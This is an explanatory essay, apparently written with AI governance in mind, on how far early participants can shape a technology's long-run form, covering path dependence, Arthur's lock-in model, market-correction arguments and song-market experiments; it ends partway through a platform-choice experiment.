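# How much early participants can shape the long-run form of a transformative technology

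## What counts as early influence on a technology

People who work on a technology in its first years sometimes set features that last for generations. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, that the English engineer George Stephenson used the track width of a few colliery tramways for the early railways, and that more than half the world's railway routes still use it. Other early choices disappear once rival products, large markets and governments arrive. Economists, historians and, more recently, people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence have tried to work out which outcome to expect. In this debate, an early participant is a person or group able to act on a technology before its main design, users and rules have settled.

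In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) considered an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well, and wanted the benefit to reach the present day in a way he could have foreseen. Garfinkel thought it far from clear that this man could have done much, and had the same doubt about individuals at the start of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel.

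Garfinkel challenged an argument with three premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will make the future very different, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies will. It seems to follow that working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel accepted much of this but rejected the last step. A technology can transform the world along a course that nobody can alter, in which case it is enormously important but any one person has almost no leverage over it. Leverage here means the lasting, foreseeable difference that a unit of effort makes, compared with what would have happened if the early participants had not acted.

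The 1780 question is weak evidence, because our failure to name a useful act for the Englishman does not show that there was none. Garfinkel was also fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance work. He argued that no other area offered high assurance of long-term impact either, and that perhaps fewer than a hundred people were then doing such work with the very long run in mind. But the question does help identify what the Englishman would have needed. He had to find some feature of industry that was still undecided and that he could influence. The effect had to last two centuries, and he had to be able to judge in 1780 which outcome was better.

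### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from economics. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) illustrates many of them with a story about driving. In the story, everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road, and most people would mildly prefer the right. One early driver swerves left around a puddle. The next driver sees this and keeps left for safety, and others copy them. Each driver acts sensibly, but because of the puddle everybody ends up driving on the left, which almost nobody wanted.

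| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence | The outcome depends on the order of past events, and not only on the merits of the options | Walkers keep to the first trail across a field, though a shorter line existed |
| Lock-in | A technology or rule persists because leaving it costs each user more than staying | No driver gains by moving alone to the other side of the road |
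| Increasing returns | An option becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it | A garage fixes a common car faster than a rare one |
| Network effect | Increasing returns that arise because users benefit from using what others use | A messaging app is worth more to someone whose friends have it |
| Switching cost | What a user must pay, in money, retraining or lost compatibility, to change | A touch-typist on a new keyboard layout is slow for weeks |
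| Standard | A shared specification that lets products or systems work together; it may come from agreement, law or the market | Any A4 sheet fits any A4 printer tray |
| Converter (or gateway) | A device or method that lets two incompatible systems work together | A travel adapter joins a British plug to a French socket |
| Sponsor | An owner or government that can invest in, subsidise or promote one option | A console maker sells its machine at a loss to win players |

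Economists disagree about what lock-in means. Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the path-dependence literature, reserve the word for being stuck with something inferior when a better option exists, people know of it, and switching would not cost much. David, whose work on the typewriter keyboard started much of the argument, objected in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) that rational people would be unlikely to stay in such a state long enough for anyone to study it. He used the word neutrally, for a stable state that a system cannot leave without some outside force, whether that state is the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets. The neutral sense is more useful for studying early influence, because a good rule that lasts is as much a result of that influence as a bad one.

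David also defined path dependence precisely. A random process is path-dependent if the long-run odds of each outcome depend on what happens along the way. In other random processes, those odds are eventually the same wherever the process starts. The simplest path-dependent case is a market that can end with everyone using technology A or everyone using technology B, and can't leave either state once it gets there. If the market starts with a mix of users, early events determine which state it reaches.

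Increasing returns often produce this pattern, but Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, used formal models to show that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Constraints can also produce it. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped American firms from raising pay but let them add benefits, so firms competed for workers by offering health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the health system that developed served employers better than individuals. Employer insurance continued after the wage controls ended.

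An early participant that owns one of the competing technologies, known as a sponsor, has a means of influence that ordinary adopters lack. As Puffert explains, it can price below cost at the start and recover the money later. W. Brian Arthur's well-known model of adoption assumes that nobody owns the competing options, and in that case nobody has a motive to pay early users to choose the one with better prospects.

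### Four tests

Writers on the very long run have proposed criteria for this kind of influence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) sets three conditions for an effect: history could easily have gone without it, it lasts for an extremely long time, and it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. In a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder divide the value of any feature of the world into significance (how much it adds per unit of time) and persistence (how long it lasts), then ask how contingent that value is on a particular choice. An outcome can be undecided without any small group being able to decide it, so for the history of technology it helps to split contingency into openness and agency. Together with persistence and foresight, these make four tests.

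An outcome was open if others were also feasible. A sequence of events can seem to have many turning points even if only one outcome was possible. Page distinguishes processes in which history affects what happens next from those in which it affects the long-run outcome, and uses the westward expansion of the United States to show the difference. Whether gold miners, trappers or farmers went first may have determined which regions filled up in 1852, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California in any case. A case history that shows only the first kind of dependence does not show that the outcome was open.

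Early participants have agency only if a small group's choice decided which of the feasible outcomes occurred. If a thousand buyers each have a tiny effect, the outcome may be open even though none of them can control it. Sponsors, standards committees and the engineers of a first big project are more likely to have agency.

To count as persistent, the result of an early influence should outlast the conditions that produced it. Old machinery often stays in service simply because its owner has already paid for it. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the machine wears out. The small British coal wagon is a stronger case. In the mid-nineteenth century, colliery ownership of the wagons suited both railways and collieries, and regulation protected the owners. By the early twentieth century, according to Scott's research as reported by Puffert, modern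 wagons under railway control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. Yet the old wagons ran until the government nationalised railways and mines after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as a cheap way to deliver small loads, though Scott found that few coal users gained from that.

On Scott's account, the wagons easily pass the persistence test but provide little evidence of leverage. Hundreds of separate decisions and a body of regulation produced the arrangement, so it is hard to identify a small group responsible for it. The choice was also reasonable when people made it. The arrangement ended in an override, in which a later force removes an early choice. Here that force was a change of ownership. David gives another example, in which microwave transmission, new in the 1950s, undermined the regulatory regime of the American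 telephone industry and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

Foresight is the hardest test to pass. Someone must have been able to know, at the time, which choice was better. Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees that turn largely on this point:

- In the first degree an early choice persists and does no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left.
- In the second degree people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
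- In the third degree a better outcome was both knowable and attainable, and people missed it all the same.

They count only the third degree as a market failure, and they found no convincing example of it in private markets. Puffert replied that path dependence is interesting even without market failure, because the cases its proponents cite typically involve people who could not foresee what was coming. The two sides were arguing about economic efficiency, but they nearly agree that early participants in the well-known cases mostly did not know which option would prove better. This matters for leverage because people cannot deliberately steer towards an advantage that nobody can yet identify.

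The test needs a standard of "better", though. A firm that wins a contest over formats may have foreseen its own profits without any idea whether its format would serve the public. A feature can also pass all four tests and hardly matter, which is why MacAskill and colleagues keep significance as a separate term.

### Arrival, timing and form

A group might affect whether a technology arrives at all, when it arrives, or what form it takes. The case for individual influence is weakest for whether a technology arrives, though popular history focuses on this. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) reports that Gray had sketched a device three days earlier, and that Bell did not sketch his until 9 March, after filing. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones.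 The legal fight over who owned the invention lasted until 1879, according to an account by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), and ownership could well affect how a telephone system develops.

Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which two or more independent teams reached at about the same time. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, notes that lists of famous simultaneous discoveries show only that they can happen, and looks instead for data that also cover work nobody duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, the figure was 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. If there is a 2 to 3 percent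 chance each year that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. Clancy warns that the yearly rate may not stay constant and that ideas differ greatly in importance.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Several teams usually pursue a transformative technology, but perhaps no one else would have invented a particular keyboard layout or message format. The details of a technology could therefore be more contingent than its existence.

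Science during the First World War offers some support for this. Clancy, describing work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, reports that scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, if at all. Although scientists on the two sides had started from the same knowledge, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year until the fighting stopped, and did not fully converge afterward.

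Timing has a smaller long-run effect than one might think. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve, *v*(*t*), running from the present to an end date *τ*, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bring all progress forward by a short time *δt*, with the end date unchanged, and the future loses a stretch at today's level and gains one at the final level. The benefit is roughly

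(*v*(*τ*) − *v*(0)) × *δt*,

and the length of the future appears nowhere in it. An improvement of *δv* at every moment is worth *δv* × *τ*, which grows with that length. Say that value is 1 unit a year now and will be 10 at the end. Getting everything a year sooner is worth 9 units, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a million. A permanent improvement of a tenth of a unit a year is worth 100 units in the shorter future and 100,000 in the longer one.

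A lasting change in a technology's form is more like the permanent improvement, although Ord doubts that improvements of a fixed size are common. Ord also notes that many apparent changes of course are really changes in timing. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Scholars still dispute whether the same is true of the industrial revolution.

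Early influence therefore mostly means influence over a technology's form. Timing matters when starting earlier or later changes that form, which can happen. David argued in the 1980s that lock-in is sometimes of interest because it happens too fast, before anyone knows how the alternatives would have performed.

### Why famous cases mislead

The most cited cases of early influence are choices that lasted. Writers rarely discuss the track gauges, plug shapes and file formats that a few engineers chose carefully but that disappeared within ten years, so famous examples cannot show how often early choices last. Clancy's complaint about lists of twin inventions also applies here, because a list of successes does not give a success rate without a count of all the attempts.

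The survival of an early choice is also poor evidence that another choice was possible. The American carpet industry clusters around Dalton, Georgia, and Paul Krugman has used it as an example of an accident of location that reinforced itself. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that the first firm may have picked a place that suited carpet-making, that other towns competed for the industry, and that many plants do well elsewhere. An option can last a century whether it won on merit or by luck. Telling which happened requires evidence, from when the choice was still open, of what the rival options were and how close they came to winning.

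That evidence is hardest to get for the costliest mistakes. As David observed, these would be embedded in activities throughout an economy, and to judge one of them a historian has to imagine a whole economy that developed differently. People also repair bad choices over time with patches, workarounds and retraining. This spreads the cost of the original choice across thousands of budgets, where no one adds it up, so a harmful lock-in can look mild.

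Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Economic models establish the conditions under which an early lead could decide an outcome, but they don't show that it does, as Liebowitz and Margolis insist about their own driving story. Experiments can run the same beginning many times and measure how much the endings vary. This is the most direct test of openness, but it is limited to short time spans and small stakes. Statistical studies can include failures that people have forgotten. Detailed histories are the main source on agency and foresight, because letters, minutes and rejected designs record who chose and what they knew. Cases in which scientists set out to steer a dangerous field are especially informative about foresight, since the scientists wrote down their aims in advance. For AI, there is no direct evidence yet on the persistence test, so claims about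 it have to rest on these older cases or on reasons to think that AI will preserve early choices better than past technologies did.

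## Economic models of how early adoption can decide the outcome

When two technologies compete, the early lead needed to decide the outcome depends on how much better one is on its merits and how much each new user adds to the value of the one they choose. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Economists usually cite the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

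### Arthur's model with numbers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. They can't wait, so each takes whichever technology has the higher payoff for them at that moment and keeps it for good. R-types, who lean towards A, and S-types, who lean towards B, are equally common. Suppose their payoffs are as follows.

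| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier user of A | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier user of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier user of B |

At first everyone chooses the option they prefer. An S-type gives up 2 units of merit by choosing A, so S-types choose A only when its lead is worth more than 2 units, which takes a lead of more than four users. At exactly four the two options tie for an S-type, and we can assume that an S-type then sticks with B. At five, an S-type gets half a unit more from A. From then on both types choose A, its lead grows with every arrival, and the market has locked in. B locks in the same way if it gets five users ahead.

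Until one side is five ahead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal odds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, treats this as the gambler's ruin problem. A's chance of winning is its current lead plus five, divided by ten. From an even start, A has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the contest lasts 25 adoptions on average. A lead of two raises A's chance to 70 percent, and a lead of four raises it to 90 percent.

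The "small events" in Arthur's model are whatever determines the order in which people arrive. Nobody in the model behaves randomly, and the events are random only to an observer who doesn't know them. That observer couldn't predict which technology would win, even knowing every payoff exactly.

The result depends on increasing returns. If each earlier user subtracted 0.5 instead, as when a popular power source drives up the price of its fuel, a lead of five would push even A's natural supporters towards B. Early leads would then shrink, and each technology would end up with about half the market. The lead needed to win over a rival's supporters also depends on the strength of the returns. In the version of the model that Puffert reproduces, each user adds only 0.1, so a technology needs a lead of 21 users before its rival's supporters switch.

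| A's current lead | Chance that A wins if each user adds 0.5 | Chance that A wins if each user adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 55% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 21 | 100% | 100% |

With the weaker effect, the contest lasts 441 adoptions on average, and two early adopters barely change the odds. The outcome is just as open as before, but any small group has much less influence over it.

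### The cost of acting late

Suppose A is 40 users ahead and each user again adds 0.5. An S-type, who would prefer B on its merits, now gets 18 units more from A than from B, and an R-type gets 22 more. Anyone who wants to reopen the contest has to pay each newcomer that difference to take B. The payments shrink as the lead falls, but 36 people in a row must take B before the lead is down to four. If the two types arrive in equal numbers, the payments total about 405 units. A would still have a 90 percent chance of winning at that point.

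Paying a subsidy of 1 unit to each person who chooses B, from the first arrival until B is five ahead or A has locked in, raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent and costs about 12 units on average. Arthur concluded that timing is all-important under increasing returns and matters little otherwise. He also warned governments against trying to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind will not revive it and a large subsidy will drive out the leader.

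### When one option is better for everyone

If S-types got 10.5 from A instead of 8, both types would prefer A on its merits. A would then win from an even start, whatever order people arrived in.

A head start can still change the outcome. If B already has five users when A appears, an R-type gets 10.5 from B and 10 from A, and an S-type gets 12.5 from B and 10.5 from A, so everybody chooses B, although nobody would have if neither had a head start. With a head start of only one user, B always loses, and with two, three or four, it wins 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time.

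To overcome a disadvantage on merit, a technology generally needs a lead equal to that disadvantage divided by the benefit each user adds. An early participant can change the result with a small act when the options are nearly balanced. If one option is clearly better for most users, the other needs a large head start, which usually comes from being first to market or from spending money. In an intermediate case, where 60 percent of arrivals in the original example are R-types, A wins 88 percent of the time from an even start, but a head start of four users would make B the favourite.

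The model supports only limited leverage for early participants, because small acts decide the outcome most easily where adopters as a whole have least at stake. In the balanced market, R-types gain what S-types lose. The exception is when the technologies differ in a way that doesn't affect adopters' own payoffs. If two engines suit their buyers equally well but one pollutes the air, a few early purchases could decide something important to everybody else.

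Arthur thought the petrol car might have won because of a narrow early lead. In North America it seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car engine and cost no more in fuel. This suggests steam might have been competitive, but a design study done seventy years later can't show how steam cars would have developed with the same investment as petrol cars. Arthur also gave an example without lock-in. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s, because the ring worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades and manufacturers had access to different grades.

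### Learning which option is better

In Arthur's model, adopters know how much they will benefit from each technology, but early users of real technologies often don't. The economist Robin Cowan showed in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) that this ignorance can also cause lock-in. He treated the choice between technologies as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A player learns about a machine only by playing it, and can play only one machine at a time.

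Suppose everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B works either 70 percent or 30 percent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first adopter has no reason to prefer either option and tries B. If it fails, the chance that B is the better option drops to 30 percent, and its expected success rate drops to 42 percent. The next adopter therefore chooses A, and so does everyone after that, so nobody produces the evidence that could show B is better. If adopters give up on B as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, there is a 43 percent chance that they will eventually abandon it even if it works 70 percent of the time.

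With more patience, people abandon a good B much less often, only 8 percent of the time if they persist until failures outnumber successes by three. When B is in fact bad, the extra patience means about five more trials and the loss of one success that A would have delivered. When B is good, every later user benefits. But the people running the trials bear the losses while the benefit goes mostly to others, so individual adopters tend to stop too early. Even a planner who weighed all this correctly would sometimes drop the better option, because at some point more testing is no longer worthwhile. Increasing returns make the problem worse, since the option people choose also improves as they use it. Cowan applied similar reasoning to the history of nuclear reactors.

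Early participants need less foresight to influence the outcome well in the bandit model than in Arthur's, where they must know which option is better to tilt the market in a good direction. In the bandit model they can pay for more trials, which only requires them to recognise that the question is still unsettled and that many later users will depend on the answer.

### Expectations and the installed base

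In Arthur's basic model, people look only at past adoptions. For many products, buyers also care about how many others will join later. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products with network effects. Buyers have to guess what others will do, and their guesses can come true because they act on them.

Suppose twenty people with the original payoffs all choose at once, and each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same option. An S-type who expects the other nineteen to choose A gets 17.5 from joining them and only 10 from choosing B alone. Likewise, an R-type who expects the others to choose B gets 17.5 from joining them and only 10 from choosing A alone. Either technology can therefore win if people believe it will. This holds even in the version where everyone prefers A on merit, so a shared belief can have the same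 effect as a head start. Someone who can change expectations, through a credible announcement or an early endorsement by a large buyer, may decide the outcome before anyone buys.

Arthur found that lock-in can become more likely when adopters have rational expectations about which technology will win. An S-type who sees that A will probably win has reason to join A before its lead reaches five, so the contest ends sooner and on less evidence.

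Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied a market in which a new standard appears when many people already use an old one, and users can only move over gradually. Suppose the old standard gives everyone 10 units of benefit plus 0.5 for each of its 40 users, and the new one gives 15 units plus 0.5 per user. The first newcomer to choose the new standard gets 15 units less than the old one would give. The eleventh gets 10 less, and the thirty-second is the first to come out ahead. Early adopters bear most of the loss from a change that would benefit later ones, so the change may never start. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

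They also identified the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a market moves to a new standard too quickly. People who choose the new standard have no reason to consider the users they leave behind, whose equipment loses value as newcomers go elsewhere. A temporary price cut by the established firm can keep a rival out permanently, and announcing a product before it is ready can determine whether buyers wait for it. Such tactics leave people better off in some cases and worse off in others. An early participant can therefore have the power to trigger or block a change without knowing whether the change is a good one.

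### The case that markets correct such errors

Liebowitz and Margolis objected that these models leave out the people who would profit from preventing a mistake. They used Arthur's own second example, in which all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. After a hundred adoptions, B would be worth 34 and A only 20. If nobody intervenes, however, everyone chooses A and B is never adopted.

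Suppose somebody owns B. The owner can pay the first twenty adopters the difference between the two options, about 63 units in total, after which people choose B without a subsidy. The owner can then charge for B's growing advantage and recover the money by roughly the forty-first sale. A's owner may fight back, but Liebowitz and Margolis argued that B's owner can afford to offer more, because B will create more value in the end. Delay weakens this remedy, because once A has fifty users, the amount B's owner must pay rises from 63 units to about 207.

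Parties other than an owner can also get the better technology adopted. A large firm may gain from adopting it whatever others do, and if nobody owns the technology, its potential users can agree to adopt it together. Ordinary buyers also look ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed to people who bought FM radios in the early 1960s and CD players in the 1980s, when the older formats still had far more users. They added that the example of A and B works only because B's returns grow faster than A's. They thought network effects would usually benefit two rivals about equally.

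Converters also reduce the power of an early lead. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists them as one of the ways products come to work together, along with uncoordinated adoption, agreement in a standards body and following a leader. In the first worked example, if a converter lets each user get 80 percent as much benefit from people on the other system as from people on their own, the lead needed for lock-in rises from 5 to 21. With a perfect converter, a lead has no effect, and R-types and S-types each keep choosing the system they prefer.

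On this view, a mistake that people could have foreseen and fixed will rarely last. The worked examples fit into Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence. The balanced market is a first-degree case, because any switch away from the winner would make one type worse off. If B wins through a head start although A suits everyone better, the case is second-degree when nobody could have known at the time that A was better. It is third-degree only when somebody could have known and there was an affordable way to get A instead. Liebowitz and Margolis took this third-degree standard, remediability, from the economist Oliver Williamson. They accepted that missing a remedy in the past could count as a market failure, but thought such missed opportunities irrelevant to policy.

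They were much less confident outside markets. Religious institutions, governments and some parts of the law have no owner who can profit by selling a better version. The people who would gain from a change often cannot make an enforceable deal with those in power. They wrote that bad arrangements of that kind might be quite permanent.

### David's answer

David replied that remediability is the wrong standard because it treats the cost of escaping a bad outcome as given, when much of that cost may exist only because of the path taken. In the example with B's head start, once five people are using B, a newcomer who took A would lose 2.5 units of network benefit to gain at most 2 units of merit, so a test based only on present choices would find nothing to remedy. But if the same five people had started with A, every later R-type would be 2 units better off and every later S-type 0.5 units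 better off.

Escaping an outcome requires existing users to coordinate with each other. Avoiding it would have been a different task, because the first users would have had to coordinate with people who had not yet entered the market or did not yet know that they had interests in common. David also complained that the critics had dropped Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public action, which matters because a government might be able to correct an outcome that no entrepreneur could.

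In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argued that a path-dependent process can still end efficiently, and that markets can fail for reasons unrelated to history. The three degrees of path dependence rank outcomes by efficiency, so they cannot show whether a process was path-dependent. They also leave out who wins. When two equally good formats compete, the economy may lose nothing even though one firm gets all the profits.

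David's question is more useful for studying early influence, because the relevant counterfactual is a different start, and the cost of switching today does not measure how much better that would have been. But the mechanisms that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are real, and they change what to expect. When technologies have owners with money and some idea of the future, a lead of a few users will seldom decide anything important. These sponsors are then more likely than ordinary adopters to be able to shape the outcome. Even sponsors can lose control because, as Puffert notes, firms that plan ahead still have imperfect information.

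David advised governments to keep markets from locking in to a technology before anyone knew enough about the alternatives, and to fund better information in the meantime. This advice was also more modest than his critics supposed, since it did not ask governments to pick winners. It fits the bandit model well. Waiting leaves people without a usable technology or a common standard, so the right length of delay depends on how quickly new information arrives.

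### What the models cannot show

Small changes to a model's assumptions can reverse its result. If each option in the first example stopped improving after its third user, the largest possible network advantage would be 1.5 units, less than the 2-unit difference in merit, so A and B would share the market permanently. Arthur acknowledged that returns can level off, and said that it remained to be proven whether his results applied to the actual economy. Lewin (2001) went further in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a mostly favourable review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, arguing that infinitely many models are possible and many of them produce lock-in, so the existence of one more is not evidence.

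The numbers that determine the outcome are also hard to measure afterwards. A winning technology has had decades of improvement that its rival never received, so it may be better now because it won. Arthur expected history to contain discarded options that might have done as well, such as a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise. Clocks are an easy case because the two directions are equally good. Comparing engines requires an estimate of how well the losing design would have performed after the same investment.

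Economists have disputed who should have to estimate the losses from lock-in. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, accepted that lock-in was possible but wanted proof that the losses were large. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered that sceptics had no better evidence that the losses were small. McCloskey had suggested asking why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a supposedly better keyboard. David thought this circular, because a firm's decision today, when everyone already uses the old layout, is little evidence of which layout would have been best at the start. An early choice may have been harmful even if nobody has measured the loss, but showing that early choices had great influence takes more than a model in which they could.

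David proposed that historians take on the more manageable task of finding the points at which a technology could have gone more than one way. They should show that several paths were feasible, that each would have lasted once taken, and how one of them was selected. He warned against expecting a single decisive moment like the one in the simple models. Most technologies pass through a series of such points, and later events keep disturbing earlier outcomes.

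David's criteria fit the four tests unevenly. The first criterion covers openness and persistence. Under the second, the textbook case is an outcome that no one chose deliberately, or that a dominant actor chose for reasons that gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. A history that meets this standard is good evidence that early events mattered, but it is also close to being evidence against foresight, because the people involved were trying to achieve something else.

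## Experiments and statistics on whether early leads last

A historian who finds a point where a technology could have developed differently can't tell how often it would have. Experiments and statistical studies can give some idea because they cover many cases.

Some studies find that small early advantages decide the outcome, while others find that the better option wins almost every time. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what ties people to an early choice and in whether the researchers followed a firm, a design or a place.

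### The same songs in eight worlds

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 pop songs by bands they did not know. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

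The measure of a song's quality was its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts and so chose independently. Quality here means appeal to this audience.

In all eight worlds, popular songs led unpopular ones by more than they did among the independent visitors. The hits also differed from world to world. Overcoming Bias' *Popularity Is Random* quotes an example Watts later gave, in which the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five for downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

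Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The sorted column made success more unequal and harder to predict. Since the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable visitors, they argued that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the visitors could have removed the uncertainty about which songs would succeed.

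This is direct evidence of openness, but for a weak kind of early lead. A song didn't become more useful to a listener because others had downloaded it, so the market had no network effects. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. Each world lasted only as long as new visitors kept arriving, so the final rankings may not have been permanent.

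### How long a false lead survives

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the displayed song rankings in two further worlds after an opening period. The most popular song swapped its download count and position with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Visitors then downloaded the weaker songs more often than those songs' quality warranted.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reported in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that the swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and that the better song then gained ground in all 20. Even the former number one, now at the bottom of a long scrolling page, had caught up by the second half of the period after the swap, with 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while the recovery was still under way.

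Van de Rijt also set out a condition for a lead to last. If a fraction *s* of past choosers took the worse option, the next person must take it with probability at least *s*, or the lead shrinks. Suppose that 15 percent of people would choose the worse option if left alone, but that by chance 95 percent of the first arrivals choose it. If later arrivals settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent of them choose it. Once as many later arrivals as first arrivals have chosen, the overall share is down to 75 percent, so the next arrivals choose the worse option 45 percent of the time. The share keeps falling towards 15 percent. In Arthur's model, by contrast, everyone chooses the leader once its lead passes a threshold, so the lead easily meets the condition.

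People seem to imitate each other much less than that when the only reason to do so is the information they get from others' choices. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When everyone before them had been wrong, 37 percent gave the wrong answer too. When just one person had answered correctly, the figure fell to 9 percent. With responses this weak, the error would soon have died out in a longer chain of people, although psychologists usually cite these experiments as proof of conformity.

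To observe a false lead being corrected from start to finish, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They answered seven questions with two options each, on matters such as wallpaper, music and an imaginary election. Among people who saw no earlier choices, the less popular option got between 31 and 41 percent of the votes. Van de Rijt showed other participants false starting counts that gave the less popular option about 93 percent of the earlier choices. About half of the first hundred people to see these counts chose that option. As real votes accumulated, the false lead disappeared in all seven cases, and the option people preferred when choosing independently finished ahead.

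The results of the original music experiment also look different when one splits the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. The table gives van de Rijt's correlations between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank, averaged across eight worlds. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The last column shows the correlation that a sample of the same size would have produced if people had chosen without seeing any download counts.

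| How the songs appeared | First half of downloads | Second half | Second half if people chose independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Popularity moved closer to quality in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the songs in random order, the correction was almost complete. Van de Rijt thought it was almost complete with the sorted list too, but about half of the original gap remained there, and in one world the correlation between popularity and quality fell. The differences in the songs' success also persisted. Van de Rijt claims only that the songs' ranking comes to follow their quality, so a slightly better song can still end up with many times the downloads.

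The sorted list probably slowed the recovery because it affected which songs people heard. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) modelled each visitor's behaviour as two decisions, whether to sample a song and whether to download it. Popularity influenced only the decision to sample, and once people had listened, they went by their own taste.

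Van de Rijt tested a much stronger restriction in a smaller group of 550 participants. Each participant could choose only among options that two randomly picked predecessors had chosen, and if both had chosen the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. Under this restriction, the worse option locked in for two of the seven questions. An early participant who decides which options later people can see or try is therefore in a stronger position than one whose product is merely popular.

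### Choosing between platforms

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan studied markets with network effects in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). The title refers to the keyboard layout, which many economists cite as an inferior design that won because it came first. Hossain and Morgan reported that in sixty rounds of competition their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform", according to their summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, presented the result as evidence against the standard view that a head start can beat quality.

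*Platform Selection in the Lab*, a replication by Heggedal and Helland (2014), gives the details of the game. Each market has four people, two of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. In each period they choose between two platforms at the same time, without talking to each other. A person earns more when more people of the other type, and fewer of their own, choose the same platform. For the first five of fifteen periods only one platform is available, and in many markets it is the worse one.

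In one version, each person earns 9 points a period after fees if all four use the better platform, and 7 if all four use the worse one. Someone who switches to the better platform alone earns only 1. But a buyer and a seller who switch together still earn 7 each, while the pair they leave behind drop to 5. A buyer and a seller can therefore start the move without losing points if they happen to try it in the same period, and someone who tries alone loses 6 points once.

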